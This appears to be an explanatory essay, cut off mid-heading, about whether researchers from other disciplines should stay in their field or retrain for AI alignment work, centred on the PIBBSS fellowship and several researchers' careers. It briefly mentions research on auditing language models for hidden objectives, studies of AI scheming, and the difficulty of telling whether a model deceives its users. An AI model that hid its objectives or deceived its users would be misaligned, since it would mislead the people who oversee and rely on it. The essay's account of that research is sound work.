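# Staying in One's Own Discipline or Retraining for AI Alignment Research

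## The choice, and the fellowship built around it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI from doing serious harm. A neuroscientist near the end of a PhD, or an economist a year or two into a postdoc, can work on alignment from within their home discipline, the field in which they trained and have published. Or they can retrain, which means learning the methods of alignment research, usually including machine learning, and making it their full-time work. People tend to face this choice when a thesis is nearly finished or a contract is running out, and their next job application has to present them either as a specialist in their home discipline or as an alignment researcher.

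How big a change retraining would be depends partly on the branch of alignment research. Prosaic alignment is work on aligning AI built with today's machine-learning methods, and most of it requires knowing how such systems learn from data. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems of connected simple numerical units at the core of current AI. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what agents, goals and optimisation are. It is close to decision theory and philosophy, and a researcher can do much of it with pen and paper. An economist who has spent years on models of rational choice would find much of agent foundations more familiar than the code of an interpretability experiment.

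### Post and methods

A researcher who asks "Should I leave my field for alignment?" is asking both whether to leave their post and whether to give up their methods. The post comes with a salary, colleagues and a professional community with its own idea of what counts as good work. The methods are what the researcher does all day, such as recording from neurons or building formal models of markets. A researcher can give up either and keep the other. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

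| | Keep the methods of the home discipline | Take up the methods of alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the post** | A neuroscientist in a university laboratory applies techniques for analysing brain recordings to artificial neural networks | An economist learns machine learning and runs experiments on language models from the same university office |
| **Leave the post** | An ecologist joins an alignment organisation and models groups of AI systems as interacting populations | A philosopher resigns, trains in machine learning and becomes a full-time alignment researcher at an AI company |

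Researchers can change their methods gradually. A neuroscientist can learn enough programming to run tests on a language model and stop there if they need nothing more. Resigning is closer to all or nothing, and it may be hard to undo in academia, where hiring committees notice gaps in publications. Someone who treats changing methods and resigning as a single decision might resign to learn something they could have learned in the evenings. They might also turn down a useful job because they assume it would mean wasting ten years of neuroscience.

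### The PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is a fellowship that lets researchers from other fields try alignment work before they decide whether to stay in their own discipline or retrain. For its first round, in summer 2022, PIBBSS sought people from evolutionary biology, ecology, neuroscience, linguistics, sociology, political economy, legal theory and statistical mechanics, among other fields. Each fellow would spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project connecting their own field to AI safety, with an experienced alignment researcher as mentor. The organisers hoped that people who understand brains, organisms or institutions already knew things that would help with AI. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, supported the programme, and its partners included the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University in Prague.

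Most of the fellowship's design follows from pairing each fellow with a mentor. A fellow might know natural selection in detail. The mentor knows which questions about AI are open and can object when a comparison between organisms and AI systems doesn't hold. Under the plan for the first summer, alignment researchers proposed the projects and looked for fellows with the right expertise, so that fellows applied their knowledge to questions somebody in alignment already wanted answered.

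Twenty fellows and 14 mentors took part in that first round, according to the review PIBBSS later published. The fellowship began with a six-week reading group on AI risk, followed by twelve weeks of research. Fellows met at two retreats, outside Oxford and near Prague, with sessions on information theory, reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) and why advanced AI might be dangerous. They received $3,000 a month and could work from a shared office in Prague.

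Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić ran the second round in 2023, with 18 fellows and 11 mentors, and gave it more structure. Fellows worked remotely for the first half and together in Prague for the second. They submitted reports on their aims and progress at the start, middle and end, and presented their projects at a closing symposium. A few worked without a mentor, which the organisers allowed only when they liked the proposed direction and had evidence that the fellow could manage alone. Fellows averaged about three more years of research experience than those in 2022, and the typical fellow was a late-stage PhD student or postdoc. In its call for 2024, PIBBSS mainly sought people at those two stages, but still invited others with substantial research experience.

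PIBBSS's *New executive team and board* announced that the organisation's outgoing head was handing over to Lucas Teixeira and to Nešić, who had led operations for about two years. The parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and the fellowship keeps the name PIBBSS.

Admission was fairly competitive from the start. In 2022, 121 people applied. The organisers invited about 60 to do a work task and about 40 to an interview, and 20 accepted a place, roughly one applicant in six. About five of the twenty came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and computational cognitive science, and four from physics and complex systems (the study of how large-scale behaviour arises from many interacting parts). About three came from biology, two from economics, and one each from chemistry and computational social science. PIBBSS judged that it had done well at attracting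 philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, but badly at attracting legal theorists, political theorists and institutional economists.

Of the twenty fellows, six had negligible prior exposure to AI risk and alignment, ten knew of it but had no exposure to the technical discussions, and four had some technical exposure. The fellowship therefore reached people who had not yet committed to the field, which makes it a useful case for anyone weighing the same choice. But all of them had sought out a fellowship on AI alignment, and the organisers had then picked them from a pool six times as large, so their experience is a poor guide to how a neuroscientist with no previous interest in AI would fare.

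In 2026 the programme grew to two rounds. PrincInt advertised the summer round as three months in London, from June to September, at $4,000 a month plus support with housing. The other round, the first in winter and the first in the southern hemisphere, runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS offered $3,000 a month for full-time work in that round, along with accommodation, workday meals at the office and a return flight. It planned for a cohort of about 20 and accepted applications from every country. Applicants sent a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words, then developed a project proposal and found a mentor during interviews, so they did not need to arrive with a project. The list of welcome fields had also widened since 2022 to include mathematics, engineering and the humanities.

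In the same announcement, PIBBSS wrote that over 73 alumni had gone on to roles in government, AI safety laboratories, academia and independent research. PrincInt's home page already gave the figure 73 in early 2026, before the London round began, so the count probably leaves out that summer's fellows. The count also records only where alumni went, so it does not measure the programme's counterfactual effect. Without the fellowship, some of them would have stayed in academia, and some might have found their own way to a safety laboratory.

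A fellow can return to the old department after three months with the old methods intact, which is much of the appeal for someone undecided. But keeping a job elsewhere has drawbacks even over one summer. PIBBSS found in 2022 that academic and professional commitments could reduce the time fellows gave to their projects or influence which topic they chose. The organisers suspected that academic incentives also made fellows hold out for something like a journal paper when a forum post would have reached alignment researchers sooner. These problems come from the job rather than the fellows' methods, so a biologist who left the university but kept doing biology would not have them.

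The PIBBSS affiliate programme, which began in January 2024, is for researchers who can already pursue alignment questions using the PIBBSS approach of drawing on parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. In a call for applicants, PIBBSS offered a full-time salary for an initial six months, with possible extensions to a year or more. An affiliate can therefore leave a university job and still use the methods of neuroscience or ecology, but six months of salary is much less secure than most academic contracts.

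### What the alignment problem requires

In the year the fellowship began, Jan Kirchner and Samuel Nellessen, who both had backgrounds in the brain sciences, wrote a guide for others like them. Kirchner was then a PhD student in computational neuroscience at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt, and has since become an alignment researcher. They addressed "brain enthusiasts", their term for anyone trained in neuroscience or cognitive science, and admitted that they were biased in favour of this group.

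They began by checking who was already in the field. Using an existing dataset, they ranked researchers by their number of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers publish and discuss their work, and looked up the subject of each person's most recent degree. Almost all had studied computer science, mathematics or physics. Kirchner and Nellessen saw two possible explanations. Perhaps the problem calls for those skills, and the field has attracted the right people. Or perhaps the first few researchers happened to have technical degrees and later ones resembled them, much as descendants inherit the quirks of a small founding population. These data don't show which is right, since both explanations predict the same list. Posting on one website is also only a rough proxy for doing useful research.

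So they wrote advice for two possible worlds. In the pessimistic case, alignment is mostly a technical problem and the existing mix of backgrounds is close to ideal. A background in neuroscience is then not enough, because its findings come with many caveats and there is little reason to expect them to hold for minds far more capable than ours. AI developers also have no particular incentive to copy the brain. A newcomer needs solid coding skills and at least basic mathematics. Kirchner and Nellessen suggested applying first to the AI Safety Camp and then to a machine-learning bootcamp for alignment, and also taking some online courses in deep learning. They thought neuroscience expertise could still help in this case, because a neuroscientist will sometimes notice that well-understood biology bears on a question about AI. Pointing this out is valuable if the neuroscientist can do it in the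 technical vocabulary that alignment researchers share.

In the optimistic case, the field's uniform make-up is a historical accident, and alignment is short of the empirical knowledge that other sciences have. Newcomers should then learn some basic coding and the field's vocabulary without spending too long on either, because their advantage is what they already know. Kirchner and Nellessen recommended applying to PIBBSS or simply starting to experiment on a language model. They thought there might be easy and important projects that nobody had attempted, because so few people with the right background had looked. But they warned that newcomers have to show that their outside knowledge is relevant, using simple sentences and many examples, and should be ready for a long period in which nobody responds.

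Either way, the neuroscientist can safely begin by learning to program a little and to talk to alignment researchers in their own terms. The advice differs for the next year or two. If progress depends mainly on designing and running experiments on large neural networks, spending that time on another study of the visual cortex would contribute little to alignment. If progress is held up by poor concepts, such as unclear ideas of what it means for a system to have a goal or a value, a year of machine-learning courses adds a junior programmer but loses someone who had studied how goals and values work in animals.

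The right career choice therefore depends on what the alignment problem requires, which is still an open research question. The answer could easily differ between branches, with the pessimistic case closer to the truth for prosaic alignment and the optimistic case closer for agent foundations. Kirchner and Nellessen thought the extremes unlikely, since neither theory that nobody can implement nor observation without any foresight is of much use. They did not choose between their two cases.

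Their advice is also almost entirely about methods. A neuroscientist who finds the pessimistic case convincing could take the courses while still working in a university lab. One who prefers the optimistic case might do better work as a neuroscientist in an office full of alignment researchers, who could say within a day whether an idea was worth pursuing.

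## The case for working from one's own discipline

Nora Ammann, who ran the 2023 fellowship with Dušan Nešić, bases her argument for outside expertise on the fact that the AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet. Researchers cannot experiment on systems far more capable than today's, so they have to learn about them indirectly. They can experiment on current machine-learning systems and hope the findings carry over. They can start from idealised theories of rational agents and work out how a perfect reasoner would behave. Or they can study intelligent systems outside computing, such as brains, evolving populations, markets and institutions. PIBBSS exists to explore this last approach.

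This approach works only if intelligent behaviour follows some of the same principles whether neurons, firms or computer chips produce it. Ammann calls this a bet because nobody can be confident that it's true before trying, and because a field is safer with several such bets than with one. Her argument doesn't require perfect parallels. She considers a comparison useful if two systems do the same job and the differences in how they do it don't affect the question at hand. She takes this test from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who pointed out that electricity from a nuclear plant obeys the same equations as electricity from a windmill.

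Evolution is the best-known example. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but the humans it produced pursue many other things, and some use contraception. If training an AI system resembles natural selection in the relevant ways, a developer could train for one goal and get a system that pursues another. Anyone who has read a popular book on evolution can make this comparison, but an evolutionary biologist is better placed to say where it fails. For instance, selection acts on genes, which shape a brain only indirectly, while training adjusts a network's connections directly. Ammann thinks researchers may learn as much from where an analogy fails as from where it holds, so the bet favours people who know one of these natural systems in detail. She also warns that an analogy is only a start, and that somebody eventually has to test it or turn it into mathematics.

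Ammann made this argument when the fellowship was new. Researchers can now experiment on much more capable AI systems, which makes the direct approach more attractive, but they still cannot experiment on future systems.

A more recent version of the argument comes from neuroscience. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules, but have barely explored which training signals a system should learn from. He thinks studying the brain could help, and draws on a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a mostly hard-wired part that steers the learning with rewards, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering part has no concept of a colleague or of professional respect, yet people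 feel shame when they blunder in front of a colleague they admire. Byrnes proposes that some circuits in the learning part learn to predict the steering part's reactions, which links learned concepts to inborn feelings. If neuroscientists worked out how such circuits make people want to help each other, AI developers might be able to build a reward system with a similar effect.

Marblestone admits that the theory has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence. Byrnes thinks they won't be, and many AI researchers disagree with him. The example is also mixed evidence for staying in one's own discipline, since a former physicist assembled the theory from the neuroscience literature. But testing the theory would require experiments such as comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Those experiments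 take a neuroscience laboratory, and a neuroscientist who resigns to join an alignment organisation will probably lose access to one.

Researchers also have more ordinary reasons to stay in their own discipline. A professor's salary does not depend on the next AI safety grant, and a professor can supervise students who carry on a line of work for years. Expertise that is common in the professor's department may be almost absent from alignment research. Colleagues, judges and officials will also listen to a member of a recognised profession on matters where they would ignore an outsider. Two former PIBBSS fellows, a lawyer and a mathematician, illustrate these advantages.

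### A law professor on catastrophic risk

Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor at Touro Law Center, working mainly on climate law, when he joined the 2023 fellowship as its only lawyer. He explained his project in episode 28 of the podcast AXRP, *Suing Labs for AI Risk* (2024). Tort law lets people sue over injuries such as those from a car crash or a medical error, and the prospect of paying damages gives drivers and doctors a reason to be careful. Weil argues that AI companies have too little reason to be careful, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than the company and its customers.

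US law usually applies a negligence rule, under which a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that this rule suits advanced AI poorly because even the leading companies don't know how to make such systems safe. He proposes that courts apply strict liability instead, so that whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Courts already do this for activities they consider abnormally dangerous, and Weil gives the examples of keeping a tiger and blasting with dynamite.

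Strict liability still fails for the worst outcomes. A company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated for the deaths, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue. Weil proposes charging companies for these uninsurable risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation.

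Suppose an AI system does modest damage in a way that suggests things could have gone much worse. In Weil's example, the odds that it would kill a million people were 1 in 10,000, and the odds that it would wipe out humanity were 1 in 1,000,000. The expected deaths are 100 from the smaller disaster and, with about eight billion people alive, 8,000 from extinction. At $10 million per life, a figure US regulators use, the company imposed an expected loss of about $81 billion, for which no victim could have collected compensation. Weil would spread that sum over the accidents that people can sue for. An accident would carry a larger share if the precautions that prevent it would also have made the catastrophe less likely.

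Weil said that insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, so a company could still escape much of an $81 billion bill through bankruptcy. His framework therefore requires companies to carry insurance. In the version he presented in February 2026, in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), the required cover rose with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

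Much of the work involves details that a newcomer to law would struggle with. Courts now allow punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how large those damages can be relative to compensation. Weil is mildly optimistic that judges would adopt strict liability themselves, but thinks his version of punitive damages probably needs new legislation. He also warns that an AI safety statute could accidentally remove people's right to sue unless its drafters add a clause that preserves it. Other specialists disagree with him about how much to rely on tort law. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

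Weil's profession has also given him an audience. In February 2025 he wrote to a Rhode Island legislative committee in support of a bill on AI liability, introducing himself as a law professor at Touro (*Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil*, 2025). The letter would probably have carried less weight from someone who had left law to retrain in machine learning.

He has kept his university post. He was an assistant professor when he wrote that letter and an associate professor by the time of the Harvard talk a year later. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Prof Gabriel Weil*, he is also a non-resident senior fellow there and a member of the PIBBSS board. He has taught a new course on law and AI, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave him a grant for a research assistant, travel and other research costs, according to Touro Law's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil*.

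### A geometer on learning theory

Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, studies curved spaces and the surfaces inside them. As a fellow in 2024, he worked on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to explain how models such as neural networks learn. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model singular if different parameter settings can produce the same predictions, or if it fails a related technical condition. Neural networks are singular, but many standard statistical formulas assume that a model is not.

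One of those formulas concerns free energy, a score for how well a model accounts for a set of data once its complexity has been taken into account. (Formally, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data, averaged over all its parameter settings.) Lower is better. For an ordinary, non-singular model with *d* parameters and *n* data points, the score is roughly

misfit + (*d*/2) log *n* + a constant.

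The middle term is a complexity penalty, and it assumes that each parameter has its own effect on the prediction. A toy model that predicts *y* as *a* × *b* × *x* has two parameters, so its penalty is log *n*, but only the product of *a* and *b* affects the prediction. Watanabe's theory replaces *d*/2 with a number, usually written λ, that depends on the geometry of the best-fitting parameter settings. For the toy model λ is 1/2, which reduces the penalty by about half.

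PIBBSS reported that Liokumovich derived the smaller remaining terms of the free energy, the higher-order and constant ones, and extended a tool called the Jeffreys prior to singular models. For many ordinary models, statisticians already know the constant term. As Grünwald and Roos (2019) explain in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, it depends on an integral that other researchers have interpreted as the model's volume, roughly the number of distinguishable predictions it can make. The Jeffreys prior weights parameter settings in proportion to that volume. The usual formula for the prior gives zero at singular settings, so it assigns no weight to the settings the theory is about, a problem well suited to a geometer.

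The constant is intended for use in developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. It could help distinguish two candidate solutions that have the same λ, which the main formula can't separate. This is foundational work, so it is several steps from a safer AI system. Others have continued in a similar direction. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) links λ to how far a neural network can be compressed.

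Liokumovich has stayed in Toronto's mathematics department too. On his page, *Yevgeny Liokumovich*, he invites master's and PhD students who want to work on the mathematics of AI safety, and lists a graduate course on the subject for autumn 2026. He has also continued to work in geometry. The page lists five papers in geometry and topology with publication dates from 2024 to 2026, along with two preprints on AI safety. Journals are slow to publish, so he had written some of the five before the fellowship, but he posted at least one the following spring.

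PIBBSS describes both cases as transitions. Ammann and Nešić's *Retrospective* on the 2023 round lists the "transition of an Assistant Professor in Law to AI alignment" among the highlights, and the 2024 report uses the same word for Liokumovich's move to a research agenda that suited him. But both men kept their posts and methods and changed only their topic. Weil told AXRP that his AI work was less of a departure from environmental law than it might seem, since a carbon tax and AI liability both make companies pay for harm to others.

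The fellowship's contribution is harder to judge. Weil had known about AI risk for over ten years without seeing a role for himself, and he says he got involved through the fellowship. PIBBSS thought that Liokumovich's move might not have happened without the fellowship, but one of his two safety preprints dates from January 2024, five months before it began.

### Who pays for this work

Someone who wants to follow their example has more sources of funding now than in 2022. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched a fund for alignment research in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded grants to 60 projects. It had grown to £27 million by then. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million,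 and recipients can also get computing resources and advice from AISI's alignment researchers.

UK AISI wrote in its research agenda that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". In its call *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, it asks economists to find incentives and rules that lead strategic AI systems to good outcomes. The winners include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape people's choices. Part of their project looks at how a developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with an employee, and which may offer new ways to influence the system's behavior. The fund is also open to cognitive scientists. Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist at New York University whom UK AISI quotes in support of the fund, expects their knowledge of human intelligence to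 guide the development of aligned AI.

In February 2026, UK AISI said that applications for a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. It now says on the project's page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

Mathematicians and physicists can also apply for two-year postdocs run jointly by PrincInt and the Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto. PrincInt advertised a salary of 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars and topics such as the geometry of learning and the use of statistical physics to understand neural networks. Established academics can sometimes get funding to change topic without changing employer. Adam Oberman, a professor of mathematics at McGill University, received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2025 for his move into AI safety, according to LawZero's *Adam Oberman*, and he remains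 a full professor there. These openings mostly suit people who are comfortable with mathematics. Ecologists and philosophers have fewer options, and the PIBBSS fellowship may still be the most obvious one.

### Papers, posts and divided time

The main objection to working from one's own discipline comes from PIBBSS's first summer, when academic jobs competed for fellows' time and the incentive to write papers delayed the sharing of their results. The delay mattered because other researchers can't criticise or improve an idea they haven't seen. PIBBSS decided to be more careful about admitting people with such conflicts.

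Many people in AI safety would say that academic publishing is too slow for their field. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Someone who expects human-level AI within a few years may see no point in waiting for peer review.

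How much this matters depends on who needs to read the work. An engineer at an AI company will read a forum post, but a judge is unlikely to. Weil hopes to reach judges by persuading other legal scholars, so that lawyers have a body of articles to cite in court. His own article took about six months and ran to 80 pages. He then summarised it for alignment researchers in a forum post, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, which presumably took little extra work.

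The same Transformer piece, which largely criticises the safety community's distance from academia, gives another reason to publish in journals despite their drawbacks. Researchers in natural language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. The piece also cites researchers who compared studies of scheming by AI systems to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, and feared that a close-knit group of believers would again read too much into what they saw. Reviewers from outside the group might catch such errors, though the piece concedes that peer review in computer science works badly, with some reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the community that the piece criticises, so Transformer has no obvious reason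 to exaggerate the problem.

In 2023 PIBBSS tried to get results out sooner without asking fellows to give up on papers. It introduced three reports in which fellows had to explain how their work would reduce risk and imagine how the project might fail. Fellows also needed something to show by the closing symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. Ammann and Nešić believed that the reports increased the amount and quality of what fellows produced. That is plausible, but the reports may explain only part of the improvement. The 2023 fellows were also more experienced, and they spent six weeks working side by side in Prague, where one of them wrote most of a paper of over 70 pages.

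However, reports and symposia don't change which work a hiring committee in ecology or economics counts. A professor such as Liokumovich can keep publishing geometry and give part of his time to AI safety, but a postdoc with a year left on a contract has less time to divide and may need every paper to be recognised by the home discipline.

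## The case for retraining and joining the alignment field

Researchers who retrain and work on alignment full-time no longer have to split their week between two fields. They can choose a problem because it matters for alignment and drop it when it stops mattering, without worrying about whether a journal in their old field would publish the result. Colleagues can give them feedback every day, and at an AI company they can also experiment on models whose inner workings outsiders never see. They also build skill faster. An economist who spends one day a week on alignment needs five years to do one year's full-time work, and by then some of the methods will be out of date.

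The argument gets stronger if powerful AI is near. A PhD student who stays in academia might spend four years as a postdoc and another six earning tenure, so it could be ten years before they can safely work on whatever they like. If AI systems overtake human researchers within five years, that freedom comes too late to affect how developers build them. Someone unsure of the date can still find this persuasive if they think work done in the next few years will count for much more than work done in the late 2030s.

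But retraining also takes time, so expecting powerful AI soon is a poor reason to start a second degree. Someone who expects it in two years, and would need eighteen months to become useful at machine learning, would probably do better to start now with the expertise they already have.

### From neurons to transformers

Adam Shai earned a PhD at Caltech and spent over a decade studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford, according to MATS, which trains alignment researchers under experienced mentors. He gave up neuroscience around the start of 2024. A year later, in *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next*, he wrote that the move had been hard. He had spent much of his twenties and thirties trying to become a neuroscience professor, and he still thought of himself as a neuroscientist. He had a one-year-old daughter and didn't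 know whether he could support his family or succeed in a different field. He wished he had moved sooner, as the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had urged him to. His regret is somewhat weaker evidence for moving than it appears, because people whose moves fail are less likely to write about them.

Shai was already interested in computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems. He had read about it roughly ten years earlier and tried several times to apply it to neuroscience data, failing completely each time. With support from PIBBSS, he tried it on AI, working with Paul Riechers, a physicist who knew the theory well.

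The theory deals with processes whose inner state an observer can't see. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this forever. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a random one. If the second symbol is also a 0, the observer knows the position, because only a random 0 followed by the fixed 0 gives two in a row, and so knows that the next symbol will be a 1.

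The observer's probabilities for the hidden positions make up a belief state. Write the belief state as a row of numbers, η, and let the matrix *T*(*x*) hold the probabilities of printing the symbol *x* while moving from each hidden state to each other one. After reading *x*, the new belief state is

η′ = η *T*(*x*) / (η *T*(*x*) **1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

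A belief state contains more than a forecast of the next symbol. Before reading anything, the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the next symbol is 0. After reading a 0 and then a 1, the observer knows the random bit comes next, so the chance is again 50%, but the observer now also knows what will follow that bit.

Developers train language models to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model that does this well should keep track of belief states, in an arrangement they could calculate in advance. They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on strings from a process with three hidden states. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the theory predicted that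 the points would form a fractal. The transformer represented each position in a string with 64 numbers, and the researchers used linear regression to find a two-dimensional slice of this 64-dimensional space in which the fractal appeared. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the method.

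They also tried a process with 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same forecast for the next token. The transformer still represented those states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less well (0.31).

The theory had failed on brain data but worked on a transformer, probably because researchers can record everything inside a transformer and know exactly what process generated its training data. Shai could still use the theory and his experience as a neuroscientist in looking for patterns in the activity of many units at once. He had to learn how to train and analyse transformers. He also had to learn how to raise money, which he found harder and slower than he had expected.

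Shai and Riechers founded the research organisation Simplex in 2024. By July 2025 it had funding from the Astera Institute to enlarge its team, and it reported three further projects (Simplex, 2025). The first explained how a transformer, which processes many tokens at once, can imitate belief updating that normally happens one step at a time. The second was about how a model trained on several kinds of text works out from the prompt which kind it is reading. The third found that networks can use a more compact, quantum-like form of belief state when ordinary probabilities would take up too much space.

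In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) then trained a transformer on five independent processes at once. Each process needs three numbers, so tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking the five separately takes only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. The trained transformer used about 10. When the processes were not quite independent, it still separated them early in training, even though this made its predictions worse.

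All this work used small networks and artificial data, which left open whether it applied to real language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including both Simplex founders, gave six open-source language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes. They could read the belief states from the models' internal activity with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, and when they altered a belief state, the models' predictions changed to match. The strings used only two or three different letters, so they did not resemble ordinary prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) came closer by hiding a variable with eight states in realistic text, and found that the model tracked it too.

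Researchers outside Simplex have begun to extend the idea. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the behaviour of interacting agents and found that the models held a separate set of beliefs about each agent. They could usually alter one set without disturbing the others. Two of the four authors had also worked on Simplex's February paper, so this is only partly independent support. Still, the idea has spread quickly for one that came from outside the field. Its usefulness for safety is mostly unproven, because knowing how a model stores beliefs about a hidden process isn't yet enough to determine whether the model is deceiving its users.

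### From visual cortex and cancer to language models

Jan Kirchner, who co-wrote the guide for "brain enthusiasts", moved further from his old methods. He studied how synapses are organised in the developing visual cortex as a neuroscientist, then joined OpenAI's alignment team. He described his application on a podcast for Max Planck doctoral students, PhDnet's *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*. He is now at Anthropic, according to Foresight Institute's *Jan Kirchner*.

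Kirchner has worked on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a smaller model supervises the training of a more capable one. The smaller model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems that surpass them. He has also worked on ways to audit language models for hidden objectives. A neuroscientist in a university laboratory would struggle to do either, because the experiments need strong models and people who know how to train them.

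Kirchner did not drop neuroscience at once. In a forum post on neuroscience and natural abstractions, he used research on vision to ask whether different minds represent the world in similar ways. Neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle are found in fruit flies, turtles, pigeons and macaques, but they form pinwheel patterns in only some species. He concluded that the broad principles may be general while the details vary. A biologist might usefully tell this to an interpretability researcher who hopes that a finding about one network will hold for the next. But his best-known alignment work doesn't obviously depend on neuroscience, and his career looks much like the one the guide recommended if alignment turned out to be mainly a technical problem. PrincInt quotes him as saying that its programme introduced him to the community and gave him the foundation for the move into alignment.

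Matthew Clarke worked in cancer research before switching to interpretability as a PIBBSS fellow in 2024. During his PhD at Cambridge, he used computer models of biological networks to look for better combinations of breast cancer drugs, and as a postdoc at University College London he predicted how tumours become resistant to radiotherapy.

His project concerned sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the model's internal activity from a long list of "features", using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing and turns on independently of the others, so researchers can study them one by one.

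Clarke tested whether this independence holds in GPT-2 Small, an early and fairly simple language model, and found that it often doesn't. PIBBSS described the pattern as heavy-tailed, meaning that a small share of the features accounts for a large share of the overlap. *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* (Clarke, 2024) gives examples of clusters of features that jointly represent the days of the week, or how far the text has got through a web address. It reports that only some of these clusters can be understood one feature at a time. *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, a summary on Clarke's website, is more reassuring. It reports that most features remain interpretable individually, and that the clusters become smaller and rarer as autoencoders get larger. The finding is therefore best read as a warning about small autoencoders.

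Clarke, a cancer modeller, presents his new research as a continuation of his work on computational models and complex systems. Cancer modellers are used to asking which parts of a network act together, but he had to learn how language models and sparse autoencoders work. He has since listed a research fellowship at SPAR, an AI safety research programme, alongside a visiting position at University College London, so his affiliation has changed less than his methods.

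### Connectors and Iterators

Shai's career is the most striking of the three, but it may also be the hardest to copy. In 2024 Ryan Kidd of MATS gave $25,000 to PIBBSS and explained why in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He used MATS's distinction between "Connectors", who link exploratory theory to experiments and sometimes start a new line of research, and "Iterators", who develop an existing line through a series of experiments. Kidd thinks the few Connectors who succeed can shape the whole field, often by building an organisation around their ideas, and he named Shai's work as a highlight of PIBBSS. But Connectors take years to develop, and few employers are looking for them.

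Kidd acknowledged that his programme, MATS, mostly produces Iterators. It lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, whereas he thought 12 to 24 months would be ideal for a Connector. MATS also chose trainees to suit its mentors' plans, so it gave less weight to the trainees' own ideas.

Employers had said much the same about their needs in a 2024 MATS report. Safety teams at the largest AI companies wanted Iterators most, as did organisations with fewer than ten staff. Those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted "Amplifiers", people who help a research team grow. Connectors appeared only as the second choice for independent research, which usually means working without an employer. A biologist who retrains to improve their job prospects therefore has good reason to become an Iterator, but will compete with younger applicants who have been programming since school.

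Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable to experienced scientists. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the field lacks senior researchers who can supervise others. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with Kidd, covered why demand for Iterators was starting to change as AI coding agents made engineering skill less of a barrier. Someone who has run a laboratory and supervised students has some of the missing experience. However, MATS also found that the shortage makes employers extremely selective and that automation is raising the standard people have to meet. An organisation with too few mentors may have no one free to teach a neuroscientist who is still learning the basics. These are also the opinions of people who hire, who may choose differently in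 practice.

### Whether newcomers stay different

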